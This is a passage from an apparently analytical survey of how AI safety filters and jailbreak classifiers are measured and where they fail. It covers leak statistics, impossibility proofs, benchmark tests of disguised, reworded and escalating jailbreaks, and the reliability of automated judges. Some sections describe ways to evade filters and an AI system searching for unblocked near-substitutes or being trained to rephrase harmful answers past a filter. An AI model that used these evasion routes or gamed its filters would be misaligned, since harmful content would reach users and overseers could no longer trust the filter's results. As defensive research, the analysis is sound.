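In practice, h and r are rarely independent. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests are plain and 100 are disguised, and that the filter catches 99% of harmful answers to plain requests but only 60% of harmful answers to disguised requests. If the model answers everything, the filter blocks 951 answers and 49 get through. The developer then trains the model to refuse every plain request. Now the filter blocks 60 answers and 40 get through. Its measured catch rate has dropped from 95% to 60%, although the filter has not changed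 and the system is slightly safer.

This overlap is one reason to choose a threshold by testing the whole system. In the Jev study, a threshold of 0.60 best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an F1 score of 0.971. The paper warns that the threshold that sorts prompts best may not give the fewest harmful answers for an acceptable number of refused harmless requests. Blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway improves the filter's score without reducing the number of harmful answers.

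The leak rate also counts every answer equally, regardless of how much damage it could do. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that compares what the model provides with the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and ranks at the bottom of the scale.

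The damage from a given leak rate also grows with the model's capability. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* attributes Fable 5's unusually strict filters to the model's hacking ability. A 1% leak from that model could do far more damage than a 1% leak from one that can barely write an exploit.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers who fail can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

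1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If the filter is ten times better, so that each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. Most people would give up well before that, but an attacker can use a script to automate the attempts.

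Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula's result can be too high or too low. Repeating the same request may not help, because many filters always give the same verdict on the same text. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), for example, defines the filter as a fixed function from each request to "block" or "pass". Repetition is more likely to work against a filter that reads answers, since the model may word its answer differently each time.

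Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose half of them have no chance of success and the other half have a 2% chance per attempt. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts each, only 43% of the attackers will have succeeded, compared with 63% if every attacker had a 1% chance per attempt.

Attackers can improve their chance of success by learning from earlier attempts. Each block gives them a hint about where the boundary lies, and a method that works once will usually work again. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. If each question had an independent 1% chance of success, six or more would succeed about once in 36 billion tries. Against the older filter design, testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries. Once an attacker finds a good method, the chance of success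 on the next question is therefore far higher than the average over all queries. The attacker can also pass the method on to people who could not have found it themselves.

Defenders also respond by closing accounts and retraining the filter against attacks they have seen, which lowers the chance that later attempts succeed. Adding another filter lowers that chance too, but by less than multiplying the filters' miss rates would suggest if they tend to miss the same things.

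For these reasons, a rate per attempt is a poor predictor of how long a determined person will need to get past a filter. Cunningham and colleagues also give the time testers reported spending. Four jailbreaks against the older design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The only one that worked on all eight against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Hours are a closer measure of the effort an attack takes, but they depend heavily on the attacker's skill and tools, and a single case is weak evidence.

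### When a test finds no failures

A filter that stops everything in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 trials without a miss, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is therefore about 1%, meaning that a filter with a higher miss rate would get through all 300 without a miss less than 5% of the time. A tester needs 300,000 trials without a miss to lower the limit to one in 100,000.

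Only dangerous inputs count towards n. *Risk-certified prompt optimization* makes this explicit by defining the missed-attack rate as

R = Pr(f(x) = 0 | y = 1)

where f(x) = 0 means that the filter passes the input x, and y = 1 means that x is malicious. If a test set has 10,000 inputs but only 100 are malicious, and the filter catches all 100, the limit is 3%, not 0.03%.

Near-copies also inflate n. If a tester makes 300 test requests by rewording ten originals, and the filter treats each original and its copies alike, the test really consists of ten trials. The upper limit is then about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 30%, since it is accurate only when n is more than about 30.)

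The limit also applies only to the kind of trial that the tester ran. The paper's definition assumes that every test input comes independently from one fixed distribution, and a new style of attack comes from a different one. For example, participants in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage cascade, and none of their jailbreaks got it to answer all the target questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Taken literally, the rule puts the upper limit at about one such jailbreak per 190,000 queries. Yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The limit was correct for queries like the participants', but the experts' queries came from a different distribution.

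When a test finds one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. The production filter had one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts, so its upper limit is about one in 42,000. The older filter's measured rate was 13 in 695,000, or about one in 53,000, which is below that limit. The production filter may therefore be no better than the older one. If the two were equally strong, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the production filter about 15% of the time. The production filter may well be stronger, but these counts don't establish that, even if testers' queries are treated as independent, which they are not.

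### Why a block rate rises or falls

Changes in traffic, the threshold, the underlying model, the attackers or the filter itself can all change a block rate. Identifying the cause requires another measurement besides the block rate.

| What changes | Example | Figure that would identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | More students ask about biology, and false blocks rise | Block rate of the same filter on a stored set of exchanges |
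| Threshold | A stricter setting blocks more of everything | Block rates at the old and new thresholds on the same exchanges |
| Underlying model | A more cautious model leaves fewer harmful answers to block | Rate of harmful answers with the filter off |
| Attackers | A script sends thousands of bad requests | Precision of the blocks, and the number of accounts behind them |
| Filter | A retrained classifier draws the line elsewhere | Catch and false-block rates of both versions on the same exchanges |

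Cunningham and colleagues' results show that a filter's block rate depends on its traffic. Their version of the older design, set to stop 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. Both figures are well below the 0.38% the paper quotes for the original 2025 filter. Most of the drop from 0.38% to the production system's 0.05% must therefore come from something other than the newer architecture, such as different thresholds, training data or traffic. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, says that developers may have to retrain both a classifier and the model it guards when the data drifts away from what the classifier has learned. It also says that safety classifiers often flag neutral comments about marginalised groups, because words for those groups appear often in abusive training examples. If such comments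 made up a growing share of traffic, the block rate would rise without any increase in danger.

Changing the threshold is a policy decision, and its effect depends on the material being filtered. The Jev study tried a range of thresholds on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. The share of prompts that received answers stayed near zero over much of the range because the filter scored nearly all of them as very harmful. A developer who tested only on AdvBench might conclude that the threshold hardly matters, so the paper recommends adding harder prompts.

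Anthropic's safety margin on Fable 5 works like a stricter threshold, and it makes a false block harder to define. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign uses. It intends to block the first two categories, but the margin also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual use. If 100 blocks consisted of 10 prohibited, 20 high-risk, 40 low-risk and 30 benign requests, precision would be 10% counting only the prohibited requests as dangerous, 30% counting the high-risk ones too, and 70% counting the low-risk ones as well.

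Revisions to the filter can move the rate just as far. In June 2026, Understanding AI reported that Fable 5 had handed a user over to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?", but soon afterwards the publication got a normal answer to the same question. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a later revision cut biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. That drop could come from a much better filter or a much laxer one. Determining which requires comparing how often the old and new versions catch the same dangerous requests.

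A lower block rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker filter. Cunningham and colleagues' older design refused 0.073% of real traffic and had 18.7 high-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries. The exchange classifier lowered those figures to 0.038% and 8.9. The production system refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade (0.050% versus 0.036%) but had fewer vulnerabilities (5.1 versus 8.8 per million).

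Attackers can change the block rate a lot or hardly at all, and the size of the change has little relation to the danger. In the invented chatbot with 10 million exchanges a day, one person using a script to send 5,000 clumsy requests would roughly double the number of blocks, though none of the requests would succeed. If a new jailbreak spread and cut the strong filter's catches from 95 a day to 10, the number of blocks would fall by less than 2%.

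## Proofs and arguments about the limits of filtering

Several researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can be perfect. Unlike a test, which covers only the exchanges somebody tried, a proof can cover every possible exchange. Whether these proofs matter for a deployed filter depends on how well their assumptions fit it.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

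Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to prove that filters that use little computation must fail for some language models. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a quick way to lock a message so that opening it takes t computational steps. The steps must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help. In the best-known version, the solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The maker has a shortcut because they know the prime factors of n.

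If the model has time for t steps and the filter doesn't, only the model can decode a locked request. Ball and colleagues also showed that a locked request can pass for an ordinary prompt, so blocking everything that looks scrambled wouldn't stop it.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, set out the theorem on input filters in full. Take any model M that runs for time t per token and any source G of innocent prompts. Then there are a modified model M′ and a source G′ of adversarial prompts such that:

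- M′ gives harmful answers to the prompts from G′;
- M′ almost always answers prompts from G exactly as M would;
- no filter that runs in much less than tᵋ steps can tell the two kinds of prompt apart by more than a small margin, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide something in, that harmful requests are rare among all possible prompts, and that the filter lets innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a variant of the theorem rules out every filter with a practical running time, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

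The theorem assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that a filter as capable as the model could replace it, and would be just as hard to align. Cost is the commercial reason for using a weaker filter. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters as making fast decisions from fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length. But the theorem requires a very large gap in computing time between the two. If t were a trillion and ε were one half, it would cover filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. A filter that runs in a hundredth of the model's time costs little to run, but the theorem doesn't cover it without a stronger assumption about the puzzle.

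The best reply to the theorem is that M′ is a purpose-built model, which checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle and obeys what it finds. As Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, the theorem doesn't show that an attacker can jailbreak a given model that its developers trained honestly. Nor does the theorem alone support the conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that there will seemingly always be a way through, whatever defenses developers build. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, answers that an outside body without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works for every model, so one bad model is enough to refute the general claim. This is a fair point about a regulator dealing with a model it doesn't trust, but a developer has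 better grounds for thinking that its own model contains no puzzle-solving mode.

Ordinary models have a milder form of the weakness. Quanta Magazine reports that a follow-up team got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a simple disguise and no real cryptography. Ball and colleagues tried several simple disguises on two small open filters, using 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and 66% to 88% of the disguised ones. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts and 78% to 92% of the disguised ones. Developers can train a filter to recognise disguises like these but not a time-lock puzzle, so the experiment is better evidence about these two filters than about the theorem.

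The result on output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For any model M, there are a modified model M′ and a measure of harm such that the measure rates outputs of M′ as harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from harmless outputs of M. But this proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model. It hides the harm in ordinary-looking text, and the measure, which stands for the outside world, can take far longer than the filter to extract it. Ball and colleagues have in mind harms that are difficult to foresee, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon are closer to that case, since a person has to be able to follow them.

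The input theorem doesn't cover many deployed filters. In its proof, M′ answers the hidden request in plain text, so an exchange classifier could still catch the answer. M′ also has to work out the hidden request before answering it, and a probe on the model's activations may be able to read the result without repeating the work. Ball and colleagues limit their theorems to black-box filters, which have no access to the model's internals. The theorems leave open whether a filter that uses little compute but has access to the activations could succeed, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. A hostile developer might, however, be able to disguise the activations too.

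### Meaning, disguise and combination

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already argued that some filtering tasks are impossible with any amount of computing power. Models write programs, and whether a program is harmful depends on what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might do a long calculation and delete the user's files if the calculation ever finishes. To classify that program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every calculation.

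Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede in *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and models write answers of limited length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it. For an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. They also show that a length limit leaves only finitely many outputs, so a complete list of correct verdicts would be a perfect filter even for an undecidable policy. Such a list is useless in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens,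 and no general method can work out such a policy's verdicts for every length limit.

Undecidability also doesn't imply a high error rate. Amer and colleagues note that if people's use of a model follows some fixed pattern, some finite collection of texts accounts for, say, 99.9% of outputs. A filter that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Building it would still require correctly judging every text in the collection.

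Attackers don't follow the usual pattern. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each such output does at least λ of damage, then

expected loss per use ≥ α · σ · λ

If one use in a million is by an attacker, who has a 10% chance of success and would cause at least $100 million of damage by succeeding, the expected damage is at least $10 per use, however low the filter's average error is.

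The same mathematics allows stronger guarantees for gates on agents' actions. No general method can determine whether a program will ever send an e-mail, but a gate that checks every action can stop the program when it tries to. Amer and colleagues prove that such a gate can be exact if the forbidden actions are listed and the gate observes and can stop all of them. The proof doesn't help when the harm is in the content. Writing a file is an ordinary action, so if the policy concerns what the file says, the gate has to evaluate text, as an output filter does.

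Glukhov and colleagues give another argument that doesn't depend on unlimited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and the filter has no information about which code was used. A harmful answer in code is still harmful to someone who can decode it. For any harmful text and any harmless one, some code turns the harmful text into the harmless one. The filter therefore can't distinguish an ordinary cake recipe from a coded weapon recipe, so it must either block every output or allow every output.

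The argument's weak point is the phrase "some code". To turn a particular weapon recipe into a particular cake recipe, an attacker would need to know both texts beforehand, and so wouldn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually can't tailor a code in this way. The codes attackers can use in practice often produce odd-looking text, which a filter can flag. An exchange classifier also receives the request, including any instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues respond that judging such instructions is also undecidable in general. They leave out filters that read the model's internal activations because these offer no clear guarantee. That is reasonable in an argument about guarantees, but such a filter could still catch many coded answers.

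Their argument about composition is harder to answer. Encrypting files is part of ransomware and also of ordinary backup software. A user can ask for harmless components in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere, and a filter that judges each exchange correctly will pass them all. The user needs to know which components to ask for and how they fit together, so this should help an expert more than the untrained person who is the main CBRN concern, though the model may supply some of that knowledge too. The outputs don't have to be parts of a finished product, either. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that outputs which pass a model's safeguards can still transfer harmful capability to another model, closing about 40% of the gap between that model and an unrestricted one.

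Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating filtering as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless individually, at least when they come from the same account. A stricter remedy is to limit how much forbidden information all the answers together can reveal. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) presents a method that guarantees such a limit by randomising responses, but the tighter the limit, the less useful the answers become.

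### When a system searches for gaps

An AI system that pursues a goal can look for a way past the filter, just as a person outside the system can. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out this argument, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. If a system considers X the best way to reach its goal and its designers forbid X, its next best option is likely to be something very similar to X that the ban doesn't cover.

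One example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for that, it switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list of penalized drugs, then to paying people to administer the heroin. Each patch works until the system becomes capable enough to find new options.

The argument has three premises: the system searches for actions that serve its goal, the range of possible actions is too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes for a banned one, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Arbital's remedy is to permit only approved kinds of action instead of banning bad ones. Glukhov and colleagues consider similarly limiting a model's text to a fixed set of approved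 outputs, and acknowledge that this would make the model much less useful.

A commenter on the page, identified as Paul, replies that nobody sensible would build a system that maximises a crude goal minus a list of exceptions, so the argument mostly counts against that design. The page's author suspects that advanced systems will still end up searching for the best option in some form. How far the argument applies to filters depends largely on what the system does after a block. A chatbot whose answer is cut off usually has no further goal to pursue, but Claude Code's agent tries another way to finish the task, which may be safer or may be the same harmful action in a form that the gate doesn't detect.

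Training can have this effect even if the model never plans to evade anything. Suppose a developer rewards a model for useful answers and subtracts a penalty when a filter flags one:

reward(y) = v(y) − c · F(y)

Here v(y) is the value training assigns to answer y, F(y) is 1 if the filter flags y and 0 otherwise, and c is the size of the penalty. Suppose a harmful answer is worth 10 and the filter flags it, a reworded version is worth 9 and passes, and a harmless answer is worth 6. With c = 20, the three rewards are −10, 9 and 6, so training favours the reworded harmful answer. Raising c to 1,000 doesn't change which answer training favours, because the reworded answer never incurs the penalty.

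We can't tell from the block rate which way the training went. In this invented example, the model writes 1,000 answers and the filter makes no false blocks.

| | Before training | After: harm becomes rarer | After: harm shifts to forms the filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful answers blocked | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful answers that get through | 10 | 1 | 91 |
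| Block rate | 9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 90% | 9% |

Both kinds of training cut the block rate by 90%, but one reduces the number of answers that get past the filter from 10 to 1, while the other raises it to 91.

Training a model against a filter doesn't necessarily teach it to evade the filter. If the harmless answer earned a higher reward than the reworded harmful one, training would favour the harmless answer. Training also reinforces only what the model tries, so the model won't learn to exploit a gap it never finds, and a filter that recognises most rewordings leaves few gaps to find. But once a developer has trained a model against a filter, that filter's results are no longer independent evidence about the model. The developer needs another detector, or human reviewers, that played no part in the training.

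### Guarantees and costs

If harm depends on what a text means or leads to, these arguments rule out any guarantee that a filter will stop every harmful output of every model and pass everything else. Amer and colleagues conclude that people who write rules should replace "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker.

The proofs don't give that rate, nor do they show how much skill, time or money an attacker would need to get past a particular filter. A gap that takes a specialist months to find is much less dangerous than one anybody can find in an afternoon. No theorem could have predicted the hours that Cunningham and colleagues' testers reported, which come from attacks on real systems.

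## Tests on fixed sets of harmful and unusual outputs

A researcher can test a real filter by collecting harmful and harmless text beforehand, labelling each item, running the filter on all of it and counting the mistakes. These tests are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them, but the results depend heavily on which text is in the set and who labelled it.

### Published jailbreaks with a filter added

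Most jailbreak research tests models without filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested how many published attacks still work when a model has a filter. They merged five existing test sets and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful prompts in ten categories, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They tried ten attacks on seven models, ran six filters on the results, and used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmful.

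They mainly found that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. The table shows part of the evidence, for three attacks on GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Llama Guard is an open filter from Meta, and o3 is a general reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers used as a filter. Each cell gives the shares of requests flagged, answers flagged, and exchanges in which the filter flagged neither, in that order.

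| Attack | Answers judged harmful | OpenAI's moderation filter | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as a programming task | 54% | 1% / 53% / 47% | 39% / 77% / 21% | 97% / 97% / 1% |
| Request reworded by another model | 66% | 61% / 16% / 38% | 69% / 40% / 21% | 97% / 70% / 1% |
| Conversation that escalates gradually | 32% | 76% / 17% / 22% | 96% / 14% / 4% | 96% / 29% / 1% |

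Whether it works better to check requests or answers depends on the attack. OpenAI's filter flagged almost none of the requests disguised as programming tasks but about half of the answers, presumably because the answers were easier to read. When attackers escalated gradually, it flagged most of the requests and few of the answers.

The figures for answers include refusals, which a filter has no reason to flag, so they are not catch rates. They do limit how high the catch rate can be. In the escalating conversations, the judge rated 32% of the answers harmful and OpenAI's filter flagged 17%. Even if every flag was correct, the output check caught only 53% of the harmful answers (17 of every 32). The share that the filter missed at both stages also includes refusals, so it is not the share of harmful answers that got through.

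PromptGuard, another Meta filter, also makes the main finding look better than it should. It flagged at least 97% of the requests in every attack on GPT-4-Turbo, but it also flagged all the harmless prompts when no jailbreak was used. The results for o3 are better evidence, since it missed at most 6% of the exchanges in any attack on the two commercial models, and flagged 99% of plain harmful prompts and 14% of harmless ones. However, o3 took about 7 seconds and cost about one cent per exchange. Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds and flagged 96% of plain harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones, but it missed more of the jailbreaks. The "at least one filter" standard is also generous because an operator has to choose a filter before knowing which attacks will come.

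Small differences between the filters deserve little weight because a few of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, they show one filter flagging 99% of a group of requests but missing 29% of the exchanges.

Many of the false blocks involved alarming words in harmless contexts. One blocked prompt asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved in recent decades, while the matching harmful prompt asked how to make a bomb. The phrases "Nazi party" and "commit suicide" caused similar errors. Some of these blocks are debatable. One supposedly harmless prompt asked for a social-media thread on the most common ways people kill themselves, which many companies would want to block. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), one of the five sources for the test set, acknowledges that AI companies might disagree about some of its harmless prompts. Because the harmless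 prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, the rate of false blocks on them is a poor guide to how often a filter would interrupt ordinary users.

### Formats that the filter has trouble reading

A classifier learns from examples, and its score for text unlike any of them may mean very little. What counts as unusual depends on the filter. InjecGuard, a filter trained to detect prompt injection, flagged every programming disguise that Xin and colleagues sent to GPT-4-Turbo, but only 24% of the reworded requests. GradSafe checks whether training a model to comply with a request would change the model's parameters in a pattern typical of harmful requests. It flagged 79% of the reworded requests but none of the programming disguises.

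A model can also understand a format that a smaller filter can't. The programming disguise got harmful answers from GPT-4o 71% of the time, but only 12% of the time from Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Rewording got them 41% of the time from GPT-4o and 88% from Vicuna. This is probably because GPT-4o is better at declining reworded requests, while Vicuna often can't understand the disguised task. If so, upgrading the model without upgrading its filter can make unusual formats more dangerous.

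Encoded text gives similar results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent seven small open models requests disguised with ciphers, altered spellings and other methods. A judge model rated 62.3% of the answers at least partly harmful, the highest share among the five kinds of request tested, but only 7.1% fully harmful. In some cases, the tested model had failed to decode the request.

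They also tried two simple filters on two of the models, with 20 encoded or role-play prompts for each model. One filter scored how strange a request looked, using signs such as special characters and mixed scripts. It left the attacks' success rates unchanged at 50% and 45%. The other filter, a list of nine forbidden patterns, cut the rates to 35% and 25%. Neither filter blocked any of ten harmless prompts, but ten are too few to establish a low false-block rate.

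### Languages other than English

Filters often score well in English but much worse in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports English F1 scores of 98.6% for a general Qwen model and 97.3% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. It calls such results a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with little training data.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes the drop to training. A filter may process a language well and still misclassify text in it, because its training never tested the boundary between harmful and harmless text in that language. HaloGuard's smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 86.1% on an outside multilingual test.

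*IndicGuard* (2026) supports this explanation. Its filter, trained on English and ten Indic languages, had an F1 score of 0.891 on requests in English and an average of 0.879 on requests in the Indic languages. For answers, the scores were 0.894 and 0.884. Much of the usual gap between English and other languages therefore seems avoidable, at least where developers can get enough training data.

These tests may still miss harm that takes a different form in another culture, because both HaloGuard's own multilingual data and the outside test consist of translated English material. A good average can also hide particular failures. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses statistical methods from educational testing to separate gaps that affect a particular prompt in a particular language from the model's general weakness and the difficulty of the language or prompt.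 Image filters can also perform unevenly, as OpenAI's child-abuse classifier did across racial groups.

F1 scores from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how much of each set is harmful. A filter with a 90% catch rate and a 10% false-block rate has an F1 score of 0.90 if half the items are harmful, but only 0.64 if a tenth are. The false-block rate doesn't depend on that share, but a filter that flags almost nothing will score very well on it. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares its own filter with eleven other multilingual filters, therefore highlights low false-block rates only for filters that catch at least half of the harmful material.

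### Who decides that an answer was harmful

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so researchers usually have a program judge them. This judge is a kind of output filter and makes the same kinds of mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six such judges on 300 items. Three experts had labelled 200 of these, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the other 100 were harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

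| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Harmless items marked harmful | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The HarmBench classifier is a common choice in jailbreak research, and its 26.8% false-positive rate can badly distort a test of a filter. If a share h of the answers is truly harmful, and the judge has a catch rate c and a false-positive rate f, the judge will report a harmful share of

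R = ch + f(1 − h)

Suppose a filter cuts the harmful share of outputs from 50% to 5%, and the judge flags 87.3% of harmful outputs (c = 0.873) and 26.8% of harmless ones (f = 0.268). The share flagged would fall from 57% to 30%, so a 90% reduction in harmful outputs would look like a reduction of about half. Even if the filter let no harmful outputs through, the judge would still flag 26.8% of outputs.

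A researcher who knows c and f can correct for this with h = (R − f) / (c − f), but the error rates vary with the material. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in another, the best of the judges compared. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found 88.3% agreement on 400 answers. The 26.8% figure comes from one set of 300 items and would not necessarily hold for another.

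Mu compared six judges, five of which used the same underlying model, so most of the differences in their results came from their methods. JADES did best. It divides a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people 92.3% of the time on the 400 answers and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

Judges also define success differently. JailbreakRadar can count an incomplete answer as a successful jailbreak if it is relevant and gives some of the requested information, while JailMeter requires the answer to be sufficiently complete. Instructions that leave out a crucial step might therefore count as a success under JailbreakRadar and a failure under JailMeter. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that switching judges changed the attack success rate by about 30% for two of the models tested.

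Niloy and Rahaman found that their rule-based judge greatly exaggerated the difference in safety between Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. The judge counted an answer as a successful attack unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. By that measure, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. A second judge, a language model that assessed the content of the answers, gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule-based judge had missed refusals with curly apostrophes because its list used straight ones, and it had also counted many confused answers as successes.

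The second judge has problems too. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated it against human labels, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm than the judge did. The judge also read only the first 500 characters of each answer, so it could miss anything dangerous after that.

Human labels are not fully reliable either. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 items separately and agreed on 93.4%. One of the AI judges, DeepSeek-v3, agreed with each expert more often than the experts agreed with each other. A difference of a couple of percentage points between two filters may therefore come from the labels.

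Removing disputed items from a test set makes its labels look cleaner but also makes the test easier. The company White Circle built *CircleGuardBench* by having three language models rate each answer and discarding the answers they disagreed on. These probably included many of the borderline cases that are hardest for filters to classify. Labels can also be wrong from the start or go out of date. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an English benchmark labelled much harmless text as harmful, which made filters appear to miss more harmful text than they did. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* suggests that newer models answer some of the "harmful" requests in JailbreakBench because current safety policies no longer forbid them.

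If a harmful answer is encoded and neither the filter nor the judge can read it, the judge labels it harmless and the filter's miss doesn't appear in the results. When the filter flags an answer that the judge labels harmless, either could be wrong. In Xin and colleagues' test of the programming disguise on GPT-4-Turbo, o3 flagged 97% of the answers, but the GPT-4 judge rated only 54% harmful. At least 43% of the answers were therefore either false blocks by o3 or mistakes by the judge.

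### Exact copies and near copies

Labelling is simplest when the filter has to stop only exact copies of known text, because a computer can check for those. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. It looked for overlaps of about 150 characters with the model's training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested this filter with a well-known function from the video game Quake. The filter blocked the original function but allowed a version with renamed variables. Even without such a change to the request, Copilot produced near copies of other training text, with altered capital letters or spacing, or small mistakes.

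GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so the researchers built their own. Before the model generated each token, their filter checked whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data. If it would, the filter set the token's probability to zero and the model generated a different one.

They stored the list as a Bloom filter so that it could be searched quickly. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that never misses a listed item but occasionally matches one that isn't listed. In the experiments, they listed only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The filter caught 100% of the runs on the list by design.

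The test used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. Each model received 50 tokens from a training document and wrote the next 50. The filter made the outputs much less like the originals on average, but some were still close copies. As in Arbital's argument, the next best option is often a close substitute for the blocked one. A model that can't write "and" may write "&" instead, then continue the memorised text. Changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter, so a 50-token passage could keep 45 tokens.

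The filter did what its definition of copying required, but that definition left out much of what people mean by the word. Ippolito and colleagues also used a broader definition, which counted a passage as a near copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording developed for machine translation. By that standard, unfiltered models reproduced up to twice as much training text as exact matching had found. But the researchers warned that the cutoff could count too many or too few passages as near copies, and that a filter based on it might block a lot of original text.

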